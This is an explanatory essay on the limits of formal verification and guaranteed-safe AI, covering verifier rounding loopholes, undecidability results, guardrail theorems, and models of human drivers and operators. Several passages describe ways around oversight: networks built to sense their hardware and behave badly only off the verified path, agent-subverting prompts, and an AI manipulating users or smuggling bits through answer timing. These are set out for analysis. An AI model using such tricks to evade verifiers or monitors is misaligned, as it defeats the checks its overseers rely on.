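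A successful proof covers infinitely many points, but a rewording of the question that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers or the chatbot's reply, so a system could recognise the question every time and still claim to be human.

### Proofs in exact arithmetic

Even a proof of stability may not hold for the network that a company runs. Verifiers usually treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round. Single precision, a common format for networks, keeps about seven significant digits. In this format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum rounds back to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1.

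An attacker could build this sum into a network and make it behave well when the result is 1 and badly when the result is 0. In exact arithmetic the result is always 1, so a verifier could correctly prove that the mathematical network is safe. The deployed network's safety would depend on the order in which the chip adds numbers, which can vary between machines and even between runs.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, reports experiments with networks of this kind, which detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its arithmetic, and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier tested was vulnerable. The paper also proves that interval analysis and its variants can correctly bound a network's exact output but fail to bound its rounded output, and argues that closing this gap takes much more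 computation.

These networks were designed to mislead, so the experiments don't show how often rounding makes a proved conclusion false for an honestly trained network. A developer can often allow for rounding by leaving a margin. For example, she may need y to stay below 1.01. If she has proved that its exact value never exceeds 1, and knows that rounding changes it by less than 0.001 whatever the order of calculation, the computed value will stay below 1.01 too. No useful margin would cover the rounding error in the sum containing 100,000,000, but a developer who calculated the possible error would at least see the problem.

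Milder versions occur in practice. Wu (2025) told competitors in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. In 2026 the organisers ran every claimed violation in one fixed software environment. If an input broke the output condition only with an allowed error of 0.0001, the tool that reported it still got its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof.

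Verifiers can also be wrong because they are programs and have bugs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer to a problem, so a false claim of proof stands unless another tool finds a violation. They subtract 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, and they include some networks with known answers or hidden violations. "Proved" can also mean different things in the results. One tool's developer describes its claims that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound", and another tool sometimes falls back on conformal prediction, which gives only a probability.

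### What Rice's theorem rules out

Size, computing time, rounding and the lack of a definition are practical limits, and better methods might reduce them. Several recent papers claim there are also limits in principle. Most of these claims rely on Rice's theorem, which rules out a single verifier that gives the right answer for every program.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, who must decide from the code whether each one may run. One rule is that a program must never open a safe. Suppose a program searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program obeys this rule only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which has been an open question since 1742. A gatekeeper who could always tell whether a program obeys the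 rule could settle every question of this form, and Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no procedure can do that.

The gatekeeper can still confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until it opens the safe, but she has no method that eventually confirms every safe program as safe. If the rule is that a program must eventually answer every request, she has no general method for confirming that a program follows the rule or that it breaks it, because a program that hasn't answered yet may still do so.

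The check is always possible when the rule has a time limit. If the rule concerns only the first million steps, the gatekeeper can run the program for a million steps and see whether it breaks the rule. This may be slow, and Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always correct must take nearly as long as that run on some programs.

A feed-forward network's calculation always ends after the last layer, which is why Bollig can give an algorithm for checking such networks. Recurrent networks carry information from one input to the next, and their input sequences can be any length. His lecture notes also include a proof that a basic question about these networks is undecidable. An AI agent that writes and runs programs is closer to the setting of Rice's theorem than an image classifier is, since the programs may loop forever.

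Even where Rice's theorem applies, it does not rule out a proof about one fixed system, which is all the system's developers need. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle comes from programs built to exploit it, not typical ones. He also shows that a gatekeeper can usefully rely on a checkable list that includes everything she must allow and nothing she must refuse. She is free to decide about cases in neither group.

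Some papers have titles or conclusions that are much stronger than their theorems. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guardrail can block every dangerous program and nothing else. A guardrail could still block every dangerous program along with some harmless ones. Engineers already accept this kind of error from sound but incomplete methods.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) accepts that people can check a single fixed system. Its main claim is that no algorithm can certify in advance that a verified property will survive the system's next change to itself. This holds for a system that can change itself in any way. The theorem doesn't rule out requiring each new version to pass verification before it runs, though this might be slow and some safe changes would fail verification.

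*The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that no system can be both "AI" and "safety-critical". It argues that proving a system has no safety violations is coNP-complete. This is the counterpart of the result by Katz and colleagues. But checking whether two digital circuits do the same thing is equally hard in the worst case, and chip makers do it routinely. The paper also argues that safe policies make up a vanishingly small part of all possible policies, but developers don't choose policies at random. Programs that sort a list correctly are also a tiny fraction of all possible programs, and students write them every day.

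### Vassilev's theorem about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem instead. His paper *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which IEEE Security & Privacy published in May 2026, considers guardrails that screen the prompts people send to a language model. NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* (2026) presents the paper as a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

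Vassilev first assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its operator has a policy that blocks certain prompts. There are infinitely many of these, because adding a harmless sentence about the weather to a blocked prompt produces another blocked prompt. A checker accepts a statement only if it is given a valid proof of that statement. Vassilev proves that for any such checker, some true statement related to the blocked prompts has no proof that the checker will accept.

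The proof adapts an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It uses the statement "no program of a million bits or less prints the prompt x". Only finitely many programs are that short, and there are infinitely many blocked prompts, so the statement is true of some of them. A program can search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of this statement. The program might take 10,000 bits, about 20 of them to write the number one million. If it ever printed a prompt, it would be a short program printing something that no short program prints, which is impossible. So the checker never accepts a proof of the statement for any prompt, even when it is true.

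This is a sound way to show that some truths have no proof, but those truths are about how long a program has to be to print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail would let it through. In fact, Vassilev defines the prompts in the argument as ones that the policy blocks. His conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy needs a further step that the proof doesn't include.

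A guardrail that refuses every prompt is also a simple counterexample to Vassilev's headline claim, because it is finite and no prompt gets past it. Such a guardrail is useless, so a theorem against robust guardrails has to assume something about how useful the system must remain. Vassilev's theorem includes no such assumption.

Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt and so allow only finitely many prompts. In principle, someone could check each one and list all the bad ones. He points out that nobody could do this in practice, but that is a limit on resources, not on what can be proved. He also assumes that the policy has far fewer rules than there are prompts. This doesn't guarantee a gap either, since one rule can cover any number of prompts.

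The practical advice in both documents does not depend on the theorem. NIST recommends that developers keep searching for prompts that defeat their guardrails, update the guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attacker finds one first. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. The record of attacks supports this advice better than the theorem does. It includes a large public competition, cited by Vassilev, in which prompts written to subvert AI agents succeeded almost every time.

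## Whether a proof about a model holds in the world

Theorems about networks and guardrails concern mathematical objects, but companies deploy physical machines, which wear out and affect people. Decades before anyone proposed guaranteed safe AI, computer scientists argued about whether a proof about a program can show how a machine running it will behave. They were arguing about ordinary programs that people had written line by line.

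### Proofs that nobody reads

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) starts from how mathematicians come to trust a theorem. After a proof is published, colleagues read it, restate it in their own terms and use it in other work, and find mistakes as they do so. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. When American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results, neither group could find the error in the other's proof, and opinion shifted towards the American result only when a third group also obtained it.

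De Millo and colleagues thought nothing like this could happen with programs. A proof that a 300-line program is correct might be 20,000 lines long, and nobody would read it. They considered it impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough to do a real job.

They were wrong about that. Engineers have since verified seL4, the core of an operating system, and a small program can check such a proof, so nobody has to read it line by line. But another of their objections still holds. People's requirements are informal and programs are formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal. The payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates, and no proof can show that a formula for those rates matches what the railway meant to pay.

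De Millo and colleagues also worried about what people do once they believe a proof. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, made no special provision for errors, reasoning that verified programs should not have any. De Millo and colleagues compared this to the Titanic. A *Letter to the Editor* in the same journal praised some of their observations but complained that they had argued against a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

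### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the rising moon reflected radar signals from the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, and the station mistakenly reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officials who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

In 1960, a US missile-warning system mistook the rising moon for a Soviet attack. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving that the program met its specification would probably not have prevented the false alarm, because the specification would have come from people who had not thought of the moon.

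Smith separates the relationship between a program and a model from the relationship between the model and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs and descriptions correspond to models, but when he wrote, nobody had a theory of how models correspond to the world. A proof of correctness does not address this second relationship. It shows only that a program and a specification agree, which is why he would call it a proof of "relative consistency".

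Some of the errors a proof leaves are easy to find. If a specification asks for two numbers that multiply to give 14, a program can meet it by returning 1 and 14. If someone then forbids 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Omissions from a model of the surroundings are harder to notice. Traffic lights that detect cars by their metal often fail to detect bicycles, and Smith once saw the cross-traffic get a green light while a tractor was still halfway over the junction. At Thule, an attempt to override the moonrise alarm failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

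A simulation would not reveal such gaps, because programmers build the simulator from the same model. Smith puts more trust in programs that have run for a long time where people will use them. He admits that this doesn't help with a missile defence system, because nobody wants to test one in a real war.

### Fetzer and his critics

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, used the gap to argue that verification, as a completely reliable way to guarantee what programs do, is "not even a theoretical possibility". He reasoned that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer causes physical events, and people can learn about causes only by observing them.

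Fetzer's argument provoked many angry letters. One of them, *Editorial Process Verification*, objected that the purpose of verification had never been to give an absolute guarantee. In 1989 the logician Jon Barwise responded more calmly in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He thought that Fetzer had clearly distinguished a computer from a mathematical model of it, but that people working on verification sometimes confused the two. A theorem about the model can be certain, but there is usually no way to prove that the model fits the computer. The same is true of all applied mathematics, and engineers still have good reason to believe many of its results.

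A reader then pointed out that Barwise had misquoted Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification. Hoare had written that people can in principle deduce from a program's text every consequence of running it "in any given environment." Barwise replied that the omitted phrase about the environment had two meanings. If the environment is the physical surroundings, Fetzer's argument applies and the deduction is impossible. If it is a mathematical description of them, the deduction is possible, but it is only as useful as the description is accurate.

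A model's accuracy depends on what it describes. Barwise thought models of computers were unusually good because people had designed the machines and understood them. He thought models of users and their surroundings were much worse, and that many of the faults programmers called bugs were really situations nobody had anticipated.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, describes a search for faults in CompCert, a verified compiler, that found bugs in its unverified parts. He says the evidence suggests that people do not find bugs in verified code. The team behind seL4, a verified operating system kernel, still tests the code that its proof assumes is correct, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface is what people intended. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would abandon testing. That seems right for software,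 because the physical gates on a chip follow the rules of logic so closely that a theorem about the logic is very good evidence about the chip.

### Dickson's objections

Unlike the weather or the human body, chips are built to behave like their models. Dickson argued in a 2024 critique that proofs manipulate symbols, so any guarantee about an AI system in the world will really be about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations of it". *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes this passage and then answers it.

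His example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. By his account, the formal guarantee covered only the internal workings of the onboard software. Nobody had proved anything about the descent, or even that the software would keep running if a transistor failed. The rover landed safely in February 2021. Its engineers had good reason to expect this, but much of it was empirical, such as the Curiosity rover's landing by the same method in 2012.

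Dickson thinks the threats people fear most from AI are much harder to describe than a landing, since they involve living bodies and whole societies. Even a prover with the right rules would need to know the initial state of the relevant parts of the world in more detail than anyone can measure. Someone would also have to show that the actual machine is the one described in the proof.

This last objection has a partial answer. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single weight in a network changes its hash. An inspector can therefore check that a file contains the verified network. She can't be sure that the chip is running that file, because a machine that somebody has tampered with could report the right hash while running a different one. So she has to trust the manufacturer or look inside the chip. Taking a chip apart layer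 by layer destroys it, so she would examine a few and infer that the rest are the same, much as the technician inferred something about all evenings from 1,000 of them.

### Bounds in place of exact descriptions

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every guarantee concerns a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything the real system might do. An engineer can be right that a part will stay below 50 degrees without knowing its exact temperature. She can also bound an unknown probability, for example by allowing a valve to stick at any rate up to one day in 1,000 and proving a result that holds for all those rates.

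This largely answers the objection about initial conditions for a system like the thermostat, whose proof needed a starting temperature between 19 and 21 degrees, not an exact reading. The Mars engineers could likewise set limits on the wind, air density and engine thrust during the descent, and try to prove that every combination within those limits ends in a soft landing.

A bound on uncertainty helps less when small differences grow. Suppose uncertainty about an object's position doubles every second. One millimetre becomes about a metre after ten seconds and about a kilometre after twenty. After a minute, the bound is still true but too wide to be useful.

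One way around this is to prove less at a time. In a design called black-box simplex, an advanced controller runs the machine while a simpler, more cautious one stands by. The verifier only has to show that for at least the next two steps, the machine will stay where the simple controller could still keep it safe, not that the advanced controller will always do so. For a car, that might mean still having room to brake. The design depends on having a safe fallback, such as stopping, which a car can usually do but a spacecraft halfway through its descent can't.

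Engineers can also monitor a machine in use and switch to the cautious controller when its measurements fall outside what the model allows. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest thing to simulate, and the researchers approximated it with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how large the resulting error can be, but a monitor could detect when the real ball moves differently from the simulated one.

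A monitor can detect only departures from the model that its sensors pick up. If a curtain hangs over the thermostat's thermometer, the monitor gets the same misleading readings as the controller. The monitor also has to detect the problem while there is time to act. In table tennis, a late warning means a lost point, but after the release of an infectious virus, there may be no cautious controller to switch to.

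### A virus, simulated or bounded

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesis machines is a good test of the two positions, because the machines would have to refuse any sequence without a proof that it is safe for people.

Suppose the prover tries to simulate what the product would do inside a person. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. Simulations that follow individual atoms usually advance by about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating a single day takes nearly 10²⁰ steps. Even with only one calculation per atom per step, a computer doing 10¹⁸ calculations a second would need about 2 × 10²² years. The result would cover one day in one person, and the prover would first have to find the position of every atom in her body, so Dickson is plainly right about this approach.

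A defender of overapproximation would check whether the virus can attach to human cells instead of simulating the body. A virus can multiply only inside a cell, and many viruses enter by attaching one of their surface proteins to a molecule on the outside of the cell. The defender could list every protein that the sequence might encode and try to prove that none of them can attach to anything on the surface of a human cell. If none can, the defender would argue, the virus cannot infect anyone. This argument covers every person, whatever the state of their immune system, and human cells have only a few thousand kinds of surface protein to check.

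The bound isn't sound. Antibodies left over from an earlier dengue infection can coat a dengue virus without disabling it, and some immune cells then take in the antibody with the virus attached. The antibody attaches to the cell, so a check of the viral proteins would miss this route of entry. A sequence can also do harm without any virus entering a human cell. Diphtheria bacteria, for example, make their toxin using a gene from a virus that infects bacteria.

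The prover could add conditions for antibodies, toxins, and the mutations that a virus picks up as it spreads. But she would be working from the routes that biologists have discovered so far. She would also have to calculate whether two proteins can attach to each other, and the best tools for predicting protein shapes are themselves trained networks with no proved limit on their errors.

She could allow for those errors by rejecting every protein that might attach to a human cell. That would rule out insulin, which works by attaching to cells, along with many antibody drugs for cancer and the modified viruses that doctors use to carry working genes into patients' cells. A regulator could make an exception for insulin because doctors have given it to patients since 1922, but that exception would be based on a century of observation instead of a proof.

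So the bound would reject some of the most valuable products in medicine and still miss some of the dangerous ones. A better bound may exist, but whoever proposes it will need to show that it covers the routes nobody has listed and still allows laboratories to do enough biology.

### Perception contracts

Overapproximation has worked better for vehicles. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the work of Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, whose team has proved safety properties of systems that keep cars in their lanes and land aircraft. These vehicles use neural networks to estimate their position from camera images, and a conventional controller acts on the estimate.

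Mitra's team assumes that the vehicle would be safe if it perceived its surroundings perfectly, then works out how much perception error it can tolerate. A perception contract is a commitment that the network's estimates will stay within that error. Nautilus compares this to driving with a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour. The driver can avoid speeding by keeping the needle at least 5 below the limit, without knowing how the speedometer works.

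A car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide can be 0.85 metres off centre before it crosses a line. Suppose a network estimates the car's position, and engineers have proved that the controller always keeps the *estimated* position within 0.4 metres of the centre. If the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres, the car is never more than 0.7 metres off centre, so it stays in its lane. The 0.3-metre limit is the only fact about the network that the proof uses, even if the network has millions of weights.

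The proof does not show that the figure is correct. Mitra describes the guarantee that a particular network meets its contract as statistical. Suppose testers compare the network's estimates with measured positions for 3,000 randomly chosen images and find no error above 0.3 metres. By the 3/n rule, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one image in 1,000 breaks the contract. At ten images a second, the network could still break it about every 100 seconds. An isolated bad estimate may do no harm, because the car hardly moves sideways in a tenth of a second, but fog can spoil hundreds of images in a row. The contract therefore has to state how much fog, rain and glare it allows, and someone has to check that conditions stay within those limits.

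Even so, this is much better than counting crashes over the hundreds of millions of miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, which would take years. Because of the proof, testers can measure the network's error instead. Every image shows how close the error came to 0.3 metres, so they can learn a lot in an afternoon.

In early 2024 the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method on the problem of landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aircraft. Boeing's Dragos Margineantu told Nautilus that the hard part would be determining the uncertainty, since most errors come from things people wrongly think they know.

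### Where the bound comes from

Establishing that a model overapproximates reality requires empirical evidence. Someone could prove that a simple model includes every behaviour of a more detailed one. For example, the thermostat's ceiling of 27 degrees an hour follows from the equation for how the room heats. But that equation includes the heater's power, which somebody had to measure or take from the label. A model of the heater's wiring could replace the label, but it would contain numbers of its own. However many models we add, our reason for believing the most detailed one is still that measurements support it.

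Even a model based on fundamental physics depends on experimental evidence. Physicists have equations that, as far as anyone has been able to test, cover everything in ordinary life, but they believe those equations because of experiments. Nobody can calculate what a living cell will do directly from the equations, so biologists use approximations that they check against real cells.

Smith, Fetzer and Dickson are right on this point, and a careful defender of guaranteed safe AI can agree with them. But a guarantee can still give more assurance than the tests it was meant to improve on, because the evidence for a bound can be far stronger than any direct evidence that a system is safe. For example, if a heater on a household circuit draws much more power than the fuse allows, the fuse soon cuts it off. That claim rests on the conservation of energy and over a century of experience with fuses,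 and it holds whatever is inside the heater, including parts that nobody thought of.

The claim about the virus has no such support. It relies on a list of the known ways into a cell, so it fails if there is another. A list of things that can reflect a radar signal has the same weakness if it omits the moon. Overapproximation lets people be vague about a cause that is in their model, but it protects them from a missing cause only if they have bounded a total to which every cause must contribute, such as energy or force.

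People still disagree about whether anyone can find bounds of that kind for the most important threats, since the bounds must be loose enough to believe but tight enough to leave the system useful. Defenders of the framework expect AI to help them build such models in time. Dickson doubts it, and he currently has the stronger argument in the case of biology.

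## Guarantees for systems that include people

Drivers may become more aggressive once they share the road with self-driving cars, whereas human cells don't change their surface in response to a laboratory's new screening rule. A proof about a self-driving car needs a description of what those drivers will do, and nobody has one as reliable as the equation for how a room warms.

### What people add to the problem

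Engineers can measure a heater's power, but they have no equation that predicts when a driver will brake, and the same driver may brake later when she is tired or thinking about work. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) describes human cognition as variable, dependent on context and only partly observable. For example, a camera can record where a driver is looking, but not whether she has noticed a lorry.

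People also adapt, so a description that was accurate before a system arrived may be wrong afterwards. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, explain how this can make a simulator inaccurate. Suppose engineers have confirmed that a simulator predicts the accident rate of their driving software to within one in a billion. They then release a new version which, with a probability of one in 100 million, makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulator contains no confused drivers, because the old version never confused anyone, it will miss a risk ten times as large as the error the engineers had checked for.

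Harm to people can also be much harder to define than a collision. Suppose a chatbot persuades someone to leave her husband. Whether it harmed her depends on the marriage, what she wanted, and perhaps how she feels about it ten years later.

A persuasive system can also act through its users. A chatbot that can only send text may still get a user to transfer money, unlock a door or run a program. A heater affects a room only by heating it, so an engineer can bound its effects by limiting its power. To bound the chatbot's effects, a verifier would have to consider everything its users could be talked into doing.

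### Building a model of a driver

The most cautious model of traffic would let other drivers do anything their cars physically can. It would be sound, but a verifier using it would almost always report a possible crash, since any nearby car could swerve into the car being verified. Engineers therefore need a narrower description of what drivers do.

Models of human behaviour written by hand tend to miss how much people vary, while models learned from data depend on which features engineers chose to record and how good the recordings are. Experts can combine the two approaches by choosing the model's structure, fitting it to data from volunteers in a driving simulator, and continuing to update it while a car is in use. The model includes probabilities where the data support them and allows a range of behaviour elsewhere.

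As with the valve that might stick, the proof should hold for every probability consistent with the data. If the volunteers' results suggest that drivers respond in time to between 90 and 95 per cent of warnings, the proof has to hold at 90 per cent too. But the range came from volunteers who knew researchers were watching them, and it may not cover drivers who have heard the same warning every day for a year.

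### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is based on the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver can't prepare for everything other people might do, so she assumes they will stay within reasonable limits. RSS defines those limits numerically instead of predicting what drivers will do.

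The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. Suppose the rear car is travelling at speed v and the front car at speed w. The front car may suddenly brake, at a rate of at most B. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may even accelerate, at a rate of at most a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops. The smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

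or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour). The rear car has a response time of 1 second, during which it may accelerate at 3 m/s². It then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The required gap is 25 + 1.5 + 98 − 39.1, or about 85 metres. A 2-second response time raises it to about 137 metres. The extra second adds more than twice the 25 metres the rear car covers in a second at its starting speed, because in the worst case the car also speeds up during that second.

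The formula only has to compare where the cars stop, because the gap between them is smallest either at the start or at the end. If the rear car is faster, the gap shrinks until both have stopped. If it is slower at first, the gap grows until their speeds match, then shrinks.

The rest of the proof shows that this is enough for a whole journey. The gap has to fall to d before the rear car can hit the front one. The rear car then begins its response and, by the calculation above, stops in time. If the gap becomes safe again before the car stops, the same argument applies the next time it falls to d. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this case in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with separate decisions. The paper also derives monitors from the model to measure how well the model agrees with a simulation.

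### Blame and safety

The theorem covers one kind of crash, and only if the driver in front brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a car may be physically able to brake harder than B. RSS deliberately leaves out behaviour that they consider unreasonable, so it is not a sound overapproximation of what drivers can do.

Suppose the front driver brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, and the rear car is 85.4 metres behind and reacts as slowly and brakes as gently as the rules allow. The rear car will need about 8 metres more than it has to stop, and will hit the stopped car at roughly 28 kilometres per hour. The crash does not refute the proof, because the proof assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Under RSS the front driver is responsible for the crash because she braked harder than that limit, even if she did so to avoid a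 child.

Engineers could raise B to cover harder braking, but cars would then need larger gaps and each lane would carry fewer of them. If engineers assumed that the car in front could stop instantly, the gap would grow to 124.5 metres. With cars 4.5 metres long, a lane would then carry about 700 cars an hour, compared with about 1,000 with a gap of 85 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the parameter values, because those values determine what drivers are entitled to assume about each other. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates the RSS rules in a logic of obligations and permissions, calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

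A car can also follow every rule and still be hit. If it is surrounded on a motorway, it can do nothing to stop the car behind from running into it, and the only way to avoid such situations is not to drive. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) accepts this, and describes RSS as promising that a self-driving car will never *cause* an accident. There would be zero accidents only if everyone on the road followed the rules. *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to cars with human drivers, gives its guarantee on the same condition.

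The rules for pedestrians show the difference between blame and safety most clearly. If a pedestrian crosses against a red light and is hit by a car that was too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. The car must brake if it has room to stop. It must also avoid an accident that someone else is causing, if it can do so without causing another. These rules are sensible, and a car that obeyed them would probably be safer than many human drivers. But the theorem would still hold in a city where many pedestrians died because they misjudged the lights.

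### Measuring an operator

Engineers can measure how a particular person behaves instead of setting limits on what people may do, as RSS does. Earlier research on machines that share control with a person often omitted this measurement. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014), for example, assumes a model of the operator is already available.

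In *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) built their models from recorded commands. They asked five people to steer a simulated wheelchair across a grid to an exit without hitting a robotic vacuum cleaner that moved at random. An algorithm then used each person's commands to estimate how likely that person was to choose each direction in each situation. It used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that best explain a person's choices.

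The specification required at least a 70 per cent chance of reaching the exit without a crash. For one participant on an eight-by-eight grid, the calculated chance was 54.6 per cent. The researchers computed the smallest correction that would meet the specification. It changed the probability of choosing any direction by at most about three percentage points, which was enough because small corrections add up over many moves. The wheelchair would blend the person's commands with its own to produce the corrected behaviour, giving less weight to the person's commands where those commands were likely to fail.

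Stricter requirements leave the person with less control. In a second task, three people directed a simulated drone on patrol. With a 90 per cent requirement and a tight deadline, the correction changed some probabilities by about 60 percentage points, so in some situations the drone would hardly have followed its operator.

The proof is only as accurate as the measured probabilities. Cubuktepe and colleagues calculate that 1,060 recorded commands are enough to be 99 per cent confident that the estimated chance of success is within five percentage points of the true one. By the same formula, keeping the error within a tenth of a percentage point would require about 2.6 million commands from the same person, which would take a long time to collect. Most safety requirements for a real wheelchair would be at least that strict.

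More data would not solve the problem of adaptation, because in this model the person's choice depends on the current situation and not on what happened earlier. A real user who feels the wheelchair resisting might push harder, or relax and stop watching for obstacles. Her commands would then no longer follow the measured probabilities, so the guarantee would not apply. Some models do allow for change. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses data from a user study to model how drivers' preferred level of autonomy changes during a scenario.

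Another option is to require safety against everything the modelled person might do, without using probabilities. Hajnorouzi and colleagues treat driving as a game in which the software has to win whatever the driver does. Their software can leave the driver alone, give her a hint or brake for her, and they derived a strategy that never lets the car pass the one in front. Whether this is stronger than a 70 per cent guarantee depends on how much the model lets the driver do. They learned their model from a simulated driver, not from people. It has 13 states and always responds in the same way to the same sequence of inputs, so the guarantee leaves out most of what real drivers do. The researchers say that it holds if the person behaves as modelled.

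### When people average out

In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann concedes much of this. She thinks the approach suits well-understood fields where small differences do not grow out of control, such as managing electrical grids and supply chains. She considers it less suitable for problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their actions average out reliably. She also does not think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that specifying safety seems intractable.

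Electricity demand is an example of averaging out. Suppose a million households each have a 2 per cent chance of boiling a kettle at a given moment. If they decide independently, about 20,000 kettles will be on, and the number will almost never differ from that by more than 700. The grid's operators can plan for this without knowing anything about any particular household. The households' decisions are no longer independent when a popular television programme ends and many viewers get up at once, but operators can check the schedule and prepare. Averaging doesn't help if the danger is that one engineer in the control room will believe a forged message and shut down a power station.

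This means the framework does not fully address one of the threats that motivate it. Ammann says it is meant for AI systems so capable that interacting with them directly may be unsafe, partly because they might exploit human psychology. A commenter asked her how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. One possible answer is to use such systems only for tasks whose solutions people can verify, but the commenter asked how much economically valuable work that would cover.

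Another commenter suggested an answer based on Ammann's proposal for limiting what an AI can communicate. If a verifier proves that a solution is the only correct one, the AI can only give that solution or decline, a choice that conveys one bit of information. The commenter assumed that people can withstand any manipulation that uses fewer than some number N of bits, so they would have to stop using the AI before it had sent that many.

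This idea is clever because it needs no list of the ways to manipulate someone. Every message has to use some information, just as every appliance has to draw power through the fuse. But the commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value for N, and pointed out that an AI could send extra information through the timing of its answers. If it can choose among 1,024 distinguishable delays, each answer can carry ten more bits.

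The limit would also rule out conversation. At Claude Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per letter, a 200-word reply carries about 1,000 bits. The scheme allows a long reply if the question has only one correct answer, such as a request for the prime factors of a large number. But a request for advice about a divorce has many acceptable answers, and the AI could manipulate the person through its choice among them.

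Hatfield-Dodds objected in the same discussion that advocates argue the approach is feasible by restricting it to closed, well-understood fields, but argue it is important because we need guarantees about current and near-future AI. He acknowledged that these were often different advocates. The objection is fair where the main worry is persuasion. It is weaker for a power grid, where a verified controller would be useful even if it did not make chatbots safer.

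### What a developer can promise

A developer might promise how a machine will behave, what will happen if people behave as assumed, or what will actually happen. The table gives examples for a car and for a chatbot that suggests medicine doses to a doctor.

| Promise | Car following another | Chatbot suggesting doses |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's conduct | It brakes at 4 m/s² or more within a second of the gap becoming unsafe | It never sends an order to the pharmacy itself |
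| The outcome, under assumptions about people | It does not hit the car in front if that car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and does not reverse | No patient gets a wrong dose it suggested if a pharmacist checks every order and catches every error |
| The outcome itself | Nobody is hurt | No patient comes to harm because of its advice |

Proof is most useful for promises about how the machine behaves, because the developer controls the machine. Even these promises depend on a physical model, since a car cannot brake at 4 m/s² on ice. Proving the conditional promise also requires an assumption about people, which the developer should state with the result. The promise most people care about is that nobody will be hurt, and neither RSS nor the wheelchair study establishes it.

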